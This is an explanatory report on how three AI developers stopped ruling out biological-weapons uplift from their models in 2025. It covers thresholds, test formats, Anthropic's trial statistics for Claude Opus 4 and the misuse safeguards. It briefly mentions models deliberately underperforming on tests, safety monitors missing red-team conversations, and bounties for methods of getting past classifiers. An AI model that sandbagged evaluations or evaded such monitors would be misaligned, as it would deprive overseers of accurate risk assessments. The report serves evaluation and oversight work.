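# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped ruling out biological weapons uplift in 2025

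## Inability claims, capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Before releasing a new large language model, the leading AI companies test how much it could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Until early 2025, they cited the results as one reason for release, arguing that the models could not meaningfully help a person without specialist training and so needed only ordinary safeguards. Within about ten weeks, three companies stopped making that argument about their newest models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, each with extra protections against biological misuse. The companies added these protections because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous, though none had established that they were.

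The tests are meant to estimate uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of success compared with working without it. Developers have mostly focused on novices, people with at most basic scientific training and no specialist experience. Anthropic explains in its safety policy that helping novices could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

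### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm if its maker deploys it in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method, already used in six British industries, to advanced AI. It described four arguments a developer could make. The model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed (inability). It may be capable of causing one, but safeguards stop it and its users from doing so (control). It may behave well despite having the ability and opportunity to cause a catastrophe (trustworthiness). Or AI advisers that have earned people's trust may vouch for it (deference).

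The inability argument starts with a red team, a group of specialists who play the adversary and list ways someone could use the model to cause the harm. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to build a weapon, so the red team designs proxy tests, which are harmless or partial tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies either. For a terrorist who wants instructions from a chatbot, Clymer and colleagues give the example of a set of questions on bioweapon development with a pass mark of 50%. The developer then tries hard to make the model pass, including by training it further on worked examples. If the model still fails, the developer has most of an argument for releasing it under ordinary safeguards.

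A red team's failure to get a model to complete dangerous tasks is not enough to show that the model is unable to do them. The model must also keep failing for as long as people use it, and outsiders must not find a strategy that the red team missed. No team thinks of everything, and users keep finding better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the tasks.

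They rated this kind of testing strong on practicality and on the confidence it could give, but weak on how well it would work as models improved. They expected developers to rely on inability arguments at first and on control arguments later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) made the same forecast later that year. It also raised the concern that the arguments that would have to replace inability had no well-established methods behind them, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed them.

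Developers had built this reasoning into their policies before it had a name. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), first published in September 2023, commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, work similarly. Each company defines capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It can release a model below those thresholds with its existing baseline safeguards.

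Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the company's earlier model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "sufficiently far below" the relevant threshold to be released under ASL-2, its baseline set of protections. OpenAI determined in April 2025 that its models o3 and o4-mini did not reach its threshold in any category it tracked.

### Three thresholds side by side

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that crosses it requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI calls its threshold High, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the full definition. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The relevant one is CBRN Uplift Level 1, which the company defines in its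 *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the act | "Significantly assist" with dual-use protocols, for a "substantial increase in ability" |
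| To do what | Create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause a mass casualty event |
| Compared with what | Tools available in 2023 | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 | Not using generative AI |

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider the three companies' definitions pretty similar in practice. That seems right for most purposes, though the differences could matter in a close case. Google DeepMind defines the person by resources and the other two by training, so a qualified biologist with no money fits its wording better than theirs. OpenAI's definition covers only the creation of known threats. Anthropic's also requires deployment, so a model that helped someone make a weapon but not deploy it could in principle cross OpenAI's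 threshold and stay under Anthropic's. Even that depends on which Anthropic text is used, because the policy has "create/obtain and deploy" while a footnote in the activation report has "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Under the second wording, help at a single stage would be enough.

All three companies' baselines for comparison leave out the newest rival chatbots, so a developer cannot argue that its model adds nothing because a competitor's model already gives the same help. The baselines are also fixed, so gains from one release to the next add up. Anthropic's baseline appears the most lenient, since the tools available in 2023 included the first widely used chatbots and those available in 2021 did not. In its own trial with people, however, Anthropic gave the comparison group only basic internet resources, which brings its practice close to that of the other two companies.

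None of the definitions contains a number. They use the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial", which leave the developer to decide how much help is too much. That decision depends on the tests and on whoever sets their pass marks. Anthropic publishes many of its pass marks but withholds some as sensitive.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold, for models that would help people who already have resources or expertise. Anthropic added its higher threshold, which covers moderately resourced state programmes, in March 2025. OpenAI calls its higher threshold Critical. The 2025 decisions concern the lower threshold.

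### Ruled out, ruled in, or neither

A developer can rule a capability out by showing that the model is below the threshold, or rule it in by showing that the model is at or above it. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all unable to show either.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card, or model card, is a developer's report on its tests of a new model) distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Most are rule-out tests, in which a poor result places the model below the threshold. Rule-in tests set a higher bar, and Anthropic describes them as much harder to carry out because they typically involve trials with people. Some tests serve both purposes. On a set of long virology tasks, a score under 50% counts towards ruling the capability out, a score over 80% counts towards ruling it in, and anything between the two calls for more testing. Google DeepMind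 sets an alert threshold below a critical capability level (CCL) to warn that a model may be approaching it. A model that reaches the alert threshold may or may not have reached the CCL.

The two marks differ because a low score on a proxy test is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Google DeepMind describes the type of information in its multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone to cause severe harm. A model cannot supply necessary knowledge that it lacks, so a low score is evidence of safety. A high score shows only that one requirement is met. The attacker may still lack equipment, materials or the tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing, which is hard to write down) that laboratory work demands, and the model may make a mistake at a step that no question covered. Ho and Berg likewise conclude that poor results are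 a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are "highly ambiguous".

Clymer and colleagues appear to hold the opposite view. They write that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability, but that showing its absence is harder. The two positions are compatible because they concern different inferences. It is hard to prove from a model's answers that it lacks an ability, because the tester has to rule out incidental reasons for a poor result, such as clumsy prompting, a refusal to answer or, in more advanced systems, deliberate underperformance. Inferring danger in the world from ability on a test requires showing that the test resembles the world closely enough, so at this step it is the presence of danger that is hard to prove.

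To rule out a dangerous capability convincingly, developers therefore need a test that any dangerous model would pass, and they need to try hard to get the model in question to pass it. They use helpful-only models, which are versions trained without refusals, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. They also supply search tools and try several styles of prompt. Even so, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls its results a lower bound on what the model might achieve with more effort.

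Anthropic noted in its activation report that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach its capability thresholds. A model far below a threshold clearly fails the tests, so the developer can finish quickly, but a model close to it produces mixed results. The developer must then decide how to treat the model in the meantime. A precautionary designation means treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold when nobody has confirmed or ruled out that it has.

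### The main kinds of test

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest tests, and the only kind that is easy to compare across models and companies. By Ho and Berg's count, closed questions with automatic grading made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in each company's latest model card as of June 2025. These tests measure quite different things. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy tests hazardous knowledge with questions that Ho and Berg liken to a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general tasks in biological research, such as finding an error planted in a published protocol.

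Open-ended questions require the model to write its own answer. This is closer to real use, since a person in a laboratory has no list of options to pick from, and OpenAI rewrote 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice questions as short-answer ones for that reason. Open-ended answers are harder to grade, however. OpenAI had another language model mark the longer answers, after checking its marks against a biosecurity expert's. Google DeepMind had specialists judge answers for accuracy, completeness and how far someone could act on them. Its questions ranged from ones a layperson might ask to ones only a PhD with years of experience could answer. Developers also set longer tasks in which the model works through many steps with software tools, and grade the finished product.

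In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, over hours or days, to find what harmful help it can give. They can follow a whole route to a weapon and notice where the model fails along the way, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. The result is a judgement, and Anthropic set no pass mark for its red-teamers, who were staff of the consultancy Deloitte. It asked them instead to report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. Google DeepMind asked its experts to estimate how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and found that they disagreed about how likely success was without it.

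Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift as defined. One group uses only the internet, another also uses the model, and graders compare their work. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans. Anthropic calls such text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, where materials, hands-on skill and persistence also matter. Trials in which novices do laboratory work would address this weakness, but they are slow and expensive. Ho and Berg found none in the developers' published evaluations as of June 2025.

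### A worked example: the Virology Capabilities Test

One multiple-choice test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), appears in all three companies' reports. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote it, and developers share it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Ho and Berg regard it as substantially more informative than the other public tests. Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and asks how to fix it. The question writers aimed for practical problems that call on tacit knowledge and whose answers are not on the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, says the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. It also notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and so measures knowledge relevant to risk but not whether a model could carry out a misuse from start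 to finish.

When SecureBio gave the questions to expert virologists, they averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own sub-fields. The score is low partly because the questions are hard, and Ho and Berg think they are close to the limits of what experts agree on. It is also low because of the format. SecureBio wrote the questions to work in three formats: multiple choice with one correct option, "multiple response", where the answer must include every correct statement and no incorrect one, and open questions marked against a rubric. The experts took the multiple-response version, which is also the hardest for models, because a guess is less likely to be right. With five statements, a blind guess succeeds one time in five if exactly one statement is correct, but only about one time in 32 if any combination might be.

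Anthropic used the multiple-response form of the VCT for Claude Opus 4 and so cites 22.1% as the human baseline. In its card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI cites an average human baseline of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, which it lists as multiple choice. It does not explain how the 40% was obtained, but the figure probably reflects an easier format and an earlier set of questions. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that OpenAI had tested o3 in the single-answer form on an early variant of the VCT with slightly different questions.

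Their figures also show that scores depend on the format. In the single-answer form, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested the same two models in the multiple-response form, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The harder format therefore lowered o1's score by 24 points and o3's by 15. The two human baselines are 18 points apart, about what one would expect if format accounts for most of the difference between them.

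A VCT score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which format was used. o3 seems to do nearly three times as well as the experts if its 59% is compared with their 22.1%, but it does twice as well when both are scored in the same format. Google DeepMind used the single-answer format of the early variant, under its old name VMQA, and published no human score beside its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues added a human score to the company's chart, but the only one they had came from the harder format, and they noted the mismatch. The easier format also hid a real improvement in OpenAI's models. On the company's own chart, o3 looked no better at virology than o1.

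### When every model passes

Reed and colleagues call expert performance a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Anthropic used that threshold on the VCT, where a model reaches it by matching the experts' score of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored higher. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, Claude went from below world-class experts on this test to comfortably above them within a year. Every model OpenAI reported on its own version of the test also beat the human average, including GPT-4o, from 2024.

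A rule-out test clears a model that fails it, so it is useful only while some models fail. Once models that nobody considers dangerous routinely pass, the next model will pass too, whether or not it is dangerous, and the developer learns nothing from the result. Passing cannot count as proof of danger, because GPT-4o would then have been classed as dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the VCT threshold, but Anthropic still released it as safely below CBRN-3, which means that the argument rested on other tests by then.

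Anthropic called the VCT "saturated" in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which Ho and Berg thought was probably a mistake. The best score they knew of was o3's 43.8%, and they did not believe faulty questions could explain the remaining gap. Later results support them. *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the test could still distinguish better models from worse ones. But Anthropic's remark concerned the human baseline, which is what matters for ruling out uplift. Once a model passes that baseline, its score no longer provides reassurance, whether it is 25% or 57%.

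A developer could raise the threshold, for instance to twice the expert score, but comparison with experts would no longer give it a reason to think that a model just below the threshold is harmless, so it would need another. If it keeps the current threshold, it needs harder tests or has to rely on the tests that models still fail. By mid-2025 that increasingly meant long multi-step tasks, red-teaming and trials with people, which take longer to run and depend more on the judgement of whoever reads the results.

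## Anthropic and Claude Opus 4, May 2025

### The last inability claim

In February 2025, Anthropic argued for the last time that its most capable model, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was too weak to need ASL-3 protections. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* relied heavily on two trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. No participant, with or without Claude, produced a convincing plan free of critical failures.

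Other results were less reassuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a long virology task, between Anthropic's rule-out mark of 50% and its rule-in mark of 80%. One Anthropic employee who used the model in the planning trials scored 91%. Some of the outside experts thought the model made too many critical errors to get anyone through the whole process, while others saw notable improvements in its knowledge of some parts.

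Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, usually writes a report that a separate Alignment Stress Testing team then criticises. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive read both and decide on the safety level. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first results were so complicated that the two teams went through several more rounds. According to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, a second-hand account of a TIME investigation, the red team spent hours in a hotel room going over test results and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by 10 days.

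When Anthropic released the model, it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. In March, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress in biology and cybersecurity, but still placed Anthropic's models at the time below the thresholds that concerned the company.

### Protections first, results second

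After the February launch, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic explained in its activation report that it wanted to be ready before the protections might be required, and to start early because it expected to need several attempts to get them right.

The May tests therefore did not have to show that Opus 4 was dangerous for Anthropic to apply the protections. Anthropic used the results to decide whether it could still claim that the model would be safe without them, and concluded that it could not. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the company wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". It called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said it might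 go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In its announcement, Anthropic described its policy in two ways that don't quite match. It first wrote that the policy requires the higher standard when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. By that wording, ASL-3 was compulsory for Opus 4, because Anthropic could no longer make that determination. Later, it presented the decision as caution that the policy allows. If the stricter wording is right, Anthropic chose when to build the protections, but under the policy it could not have released Opus 4 without them on the evidence it had.

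Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, in TIME, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". He had in mind a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Kaplan added that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

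The modelling Kaplan mentioned is probably the probabilistic model Anthropic uses to translate test scores into real-world risk. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure how well this works and gives no details of the model. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but not how Anthropic got from them to Kaplan's remark.

Perrigo also pointed out that the policy is voluntary and that Anthropic judges its own compliance. On the day of the release, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of breaking an earlier promise.

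### The biology results

Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including helpful-only ones. The people deciding on the safety level saw the highest score that any version had reached, while the published card mostly reports the final models' scores. Anthropic left chemical, nuclear and radiological testing to government partners, so the published case for ASL-3 is about biology.

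| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times uplift is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant additional risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed mark | Substantially increased risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
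| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA-screening test | Complete the whole task for at least one pathogen | Not completed | Not completed |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level |

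### The planning trial

Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and divided them into groups of 8 to 10. Each person had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, which they could use with extended thinking and research tools. Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use it. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

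The control group scored 25% on average, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. The uplift multiples, each group's score divided by the control score, were 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4 (the rounded published averages give 1.68 and 2.52). Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) added that the plans written with Claude contained substantially fewer critical failures.

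Trials of this kind were rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial for biological weapons.

The marks of 2.8 and 5 come from Anthropic's analysis of how much extra risk a given amount of uplift would create. Anthropic had already used them in February, when it explained that they applied to a "real-world" trial, in which people would have to obtain materials and do laboratory work. It applied similar marks to a written exercise to be conservative.

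No model could have reached the upper mark of five times, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the control group scored 25%, which limits the uplift to four times. Anthropic also had an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. This is probably the bar it registered before the earlier trials, an average score of 80% in the group with Claude, which would be 3.2 times the control group's 25%. The lower mark of 2.8 times corresponds to an average of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's score.

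So the result for Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of Anthropic's own threshold, but the company considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Whether that was reasonable depends on how precisely a trial of this size can measure the ratio.

### How uncertain is 2.53?

Anthropic reports the control group's score as 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 group's as 63% ± 13%, but doesn't define the ±. The first calculation below applies if the ± is a standard deviation, meaning the typical spread of individual scores around the group's average, and each group had nine people.

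1. The standard error of each group's average is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 percentage points.
2. As a share of the averages, that is 4.3 ÷ 25 = 0.173 for the control group and 4.3 ÷ 63 = 0.069 for the Opus 4 group.
3. The relative error of the ratio is approximately √(0.173² + 0.069²) = 0.186.
4. A 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, multiplies and divides 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.186), or about 1.44. The true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1.8 and 3.6.

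The tolerable multiple of 2.8 is well inside that range. With no prior view about the true ratio, the chance that it exceeds 2.8 is roughly 30%. The data are therefore too imprecise to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8, and Anthropic had good reason not to treat the result as a pass. With the same averages and spread, it would have needed nearly 120 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 2.8.

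Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points is a larger share of a low average. If those participants had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. That 2.5-point difference is well within the standard error of 4.3 points.

The ± might instead be a 95% confidence interval for each average, which would widen the range for the ratio to about 1.4–4.4 and raise the chance of a ratio above 2.8 to about 36%. It is very unlikely to be a standard error, because individual scores in the control group would then need a standard deviation of about 39 points. In a group averaging 25%, that would mean nearly everyone scored close to either 0% or 100%.

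These estimates assume that the participants worked independently, that the groups started out equally able, and that Deloitte graded consistently. The grading assumption is doubtful. In February, Anthropic put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1 times, but after Deloitte updated its rubric, the figure was 1.53. The change in rubric apparently moved the result by more than a quarter, while 2.53 is only about a tenth below 2.8.

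The interval stays above 1 under either believable reading of the ±, so the trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. It's much weaker evidence about the plans' chance of success. Earning two and a half times as many marks doesn't make a plan two and a half times as likely to work, and if every plan contains an error that would stop it, the chance of success could be close to zero in both groups. But a real attacker could take longer than two days and might find the errors.

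Anthropic was unsure how much the missing laboratory skills would matter. Most of the experts it surveyed considered tacit knowledge important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. In a small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic protocols, Claude provided no measurable uplift. Participants without Claude also did surprisingly well, which suggested to the company that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had assumed. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to settle the question.

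### Red-teaming and the virology tasks

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning helpful-only and standard versions of Claude on specific problems in weapons development. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Both new models still made critical errors that, in Anthropic's words, "would have prevented real-world success for many actors". In February, the company had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors would have prevented real-world success, without the qualifier "for many actors". The new wording does not rule out success for some people, but Anthropic did not describe who they might be.

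Anthropic developed the two long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and the consultancy Signature Science. The tasks test whether a model can work through a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Each covers a different pathogen and combines a design component with laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first, above the rule-in mark, and 0.720 on the second, between the two marks.

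Taken literally, the 0.83 was a positive finding of danger on one of the two tasks. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4's performance increased its level of concern. Some caution is warranted because the figure is a "max of 5" score, the best of five attempts, which will normally be higher than an average. The improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet also came mainly from the design component and much less from the laboratory protocols. Still, a determined user can ask a model the same thing five times, so the best score is misleading only if that user could not tell which attempt was best.

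The scores are also hard to compare with those from February, when Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a similar task under what it called its most conservative approach to scoring. In May, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have scored lower in May than in February, so Anthropic had presumably changed the task or the scoring. The fixed marks of 50% and 80% stayed the same.

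### The tests that pointed the other way

On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. All three beat the expert average, so the result did not affect whether Opus 4 needed stronger protections. In February, Anthropic had set the threshold at consistent expert-level performance across every subfield of virology, because human experts did well only in their own subfields. By May, it used the experts' average instead.

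The knowledge questions gave a more reassuring result. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with answers collected in summer 2024 from people with general science degrees, people with degrees in relevant fields and people with relevant PhDs. Anthropic treated the model as a stand-in for a novice with AI help, who would become worrying by matching experts on more than 80% of the questions, so it set the threshold at 27. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

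Anthropic had little confidence in this test because people graded the answers by hand and the scores varied. It reported 17 correct answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the February card and 18 in the May card. But grading noise of a question or two would not close a gap of ten. More likely, the scores were flat because the questions measure something on which Claude had stopped improving, or on which the experts' answers were no better than Claude's for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic doesn't explore either possibility in the May card.

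In SecureBio's DNA-screening test, a model must produce designs that would both work and get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Every model met one requirement or the other, but none met both. On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 matched or beat the human scores on questions about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but fell well short on interpreting figures, so it missed Anthropic's threshold of human-level performance on all four tasks. The models took LAB-Bench without search or specialist software, which probably lowered their scores.

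### Which results drove the decision

Opus 4 did not reach the target on the knowledge questions, the DNA-screening test or LAB-Bench. Any one of these results might have been enough to keep the model under ASL-2, based on Anthropic's general description of a rule-out test.

Anthropic did not use the three tests to clear Opus 4, and it would have been odd to do so. Weakness at reading figures is poor evidence that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, and a user could have another tool read the figures. The tests could have cleared Opus 4 only if each measured something an attacker needs and could not get elsewhere. Anthropic does not appear to have believed this about any of them by May, whatever its general description implied.

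Anthropic cited the virology tasks, the red-teaming and Opus 4's better use of tools over long, multi-step work as reasons for the decision. Several of its outside red-teaming partners also reported that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before. The planning trial also supported the decision, because its result was too close to the 2.8 mark to dismiss. These tests were longer and more realistic than the others, and they also relied most on expert judgement or small samples. Ho and Berg have questioned how well the published tests measure the underlying risk.

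Anthropic seems to have relied more on comparison with its previous model than on any fixed threshold. It wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 was clearly superior to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on key evaluations. In February, Anthropic had needed several rounds of internal argument to establish that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold, and by what margin. A model that did much better on the same tests probably no longer had that margin, even if nobody could say exactly where the threshold was.

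Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic's card does not include their findings, so it's unclear whether they supported the decision.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day and still ruled out biological weapons uplift from it. The two models scored the same on the knowledge questions, and both passed the Virology Capabilities Test and failed the DNA-screening test. The evidence for treating them differently comes from the planning trial, the red-teaming and the virology tasks.

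The trial gives that case some statistical support. If the ± is a standard deviation, the interval around Sonnet 4's 1.70 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, which is below 2.8. On the same assumptions, the 21-point gap between the two Claude groups is also too large to attribute to chance. The wider reading of the ± weakens this support, because Sonnet 4's interval then reaches about 3.0. Deloitte's red-teamers independently found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

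The evidence on Sonnet 4 has two weak points. On both long virology tasks, the model scored above the 50% threshold for ruling the capability out, and Anthropic noted only that it remained below the threshold for ruling the capability in. Participants in the planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. The company planned more analysis and testing but did not expect it to change the outcome.

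The claim for Sonnet 4 was thus an overall judgement from several tests, much like the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. It was easier to defend than a claim for Opus 4 would have been, because Sonnet 4 differed little from a model Anthropic had already judged safe under ASL-2.

### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic's policy requires it to rule out the need for ASL-4 before releasing a model under ASL-3. ASL-4 corresponds to its higher threshold, which covers help to state programmes. Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 on three kinds of evidence.

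SecureBio supplied questions on the creative engineering of harmless biological systems. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference smaller than the reported error of 0.08 for Opus 4. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model had not become much more capable. It did not find the absolute score reassuring, because SecureBio expected human experts to score only about 0.1. It also acknowledged that comparing each model only with the one before can miss a series of small increases that together cross a threshold. Opus 4's score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question, but the company considered the average more realistic because an attacker could not check which answer was right.

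The consultancy Faculty built six computational tasks on analysing and modifying pathogens. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four of them. On another, half of the outputs from the two new models exceeded the lower of two marks, and on the last, a substantial number did. The tasks were meant to test work on new problems, so Anthropic discounted some of the high scores because the models could find answers in the scientific literature or recall them from training.

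The last piece of evidence came from a single expert in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days discussing weapon design with helpful-only versions of Opus 4. The expert found some uplift in at least one place but judged the model about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the ASL-4 threshold. It called its work on ASL-4 threats preliminary, and the evidence is more limited than for ASL-3. There was no trial involving experts, and the creative questions had no firm pass mark. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model whose plans for novices contained critical failures was unlikely to be much help to a state programme that already employs specialists.

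### The safeguards

The new protections against misuse target long, multi-step help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up. The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report general methods of getting round the protections, and exemptions for vetted organisations with legitimate needs. According to Perrigo, one researcher had earned $25,000 by the time of the release for finding such a method, and Anthropic then fixed the weakness. To prevent theft of the model, the company introduced more than 100 security controls, including approval by a second person for access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)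 and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These controls are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other non-state attackers, but the standard does not cover sophisticated state attacks. Kaplan told TIME that he would not claim the system was perfect, only that Anthropic had made it "very, very difficult" to get round. In September 2025, Anthropic was still applying the classifiers only to the Opus 4 family.

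## OpenAI and ChatGPT agent, July 2025

### Three warnings before the designation

OpenAI warned three times in the first half of 2025 that its models were close to a High risk rating, and each time it rated its current models below that level. The first warning came in February, the month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It appeared in OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), which covers a system, built on an early version of o3, that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI rated the system Medium for CBRN risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Under the Preparedness Framework then in force, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower.

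OpenAI added that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It expected capabilities to keep rising quickly and its models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

In April, OpenAI repeated the warning almost word for word when it released o3 and o4-mini under a revised framework. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders that reviews the test results, determined that neither model reached the High threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that both models could help experts with planning, but considered this risk limited because experts already know a lot.

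Readers could not tell from the repeated phrase "on the cusp" how much closer the April models were to the threshold, because the phrase fits a small step as well as a large one. The April models may have been only slightly closer, since deep research already ran on an early version of o3.

OpenAI was by then running some of the protections that a High model would need. Before releasing o3, it introduced a monitor, a separate reasoning model that can block answers about biological and chemical threats. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours looking for unsafe answers and flagged 309 conversations. In a simulation on those conversations, the monitor missed four. The simulation did not let attackers change their approach after being blocked, so OpenAI relied on human monitoring to deal with attackers who do.

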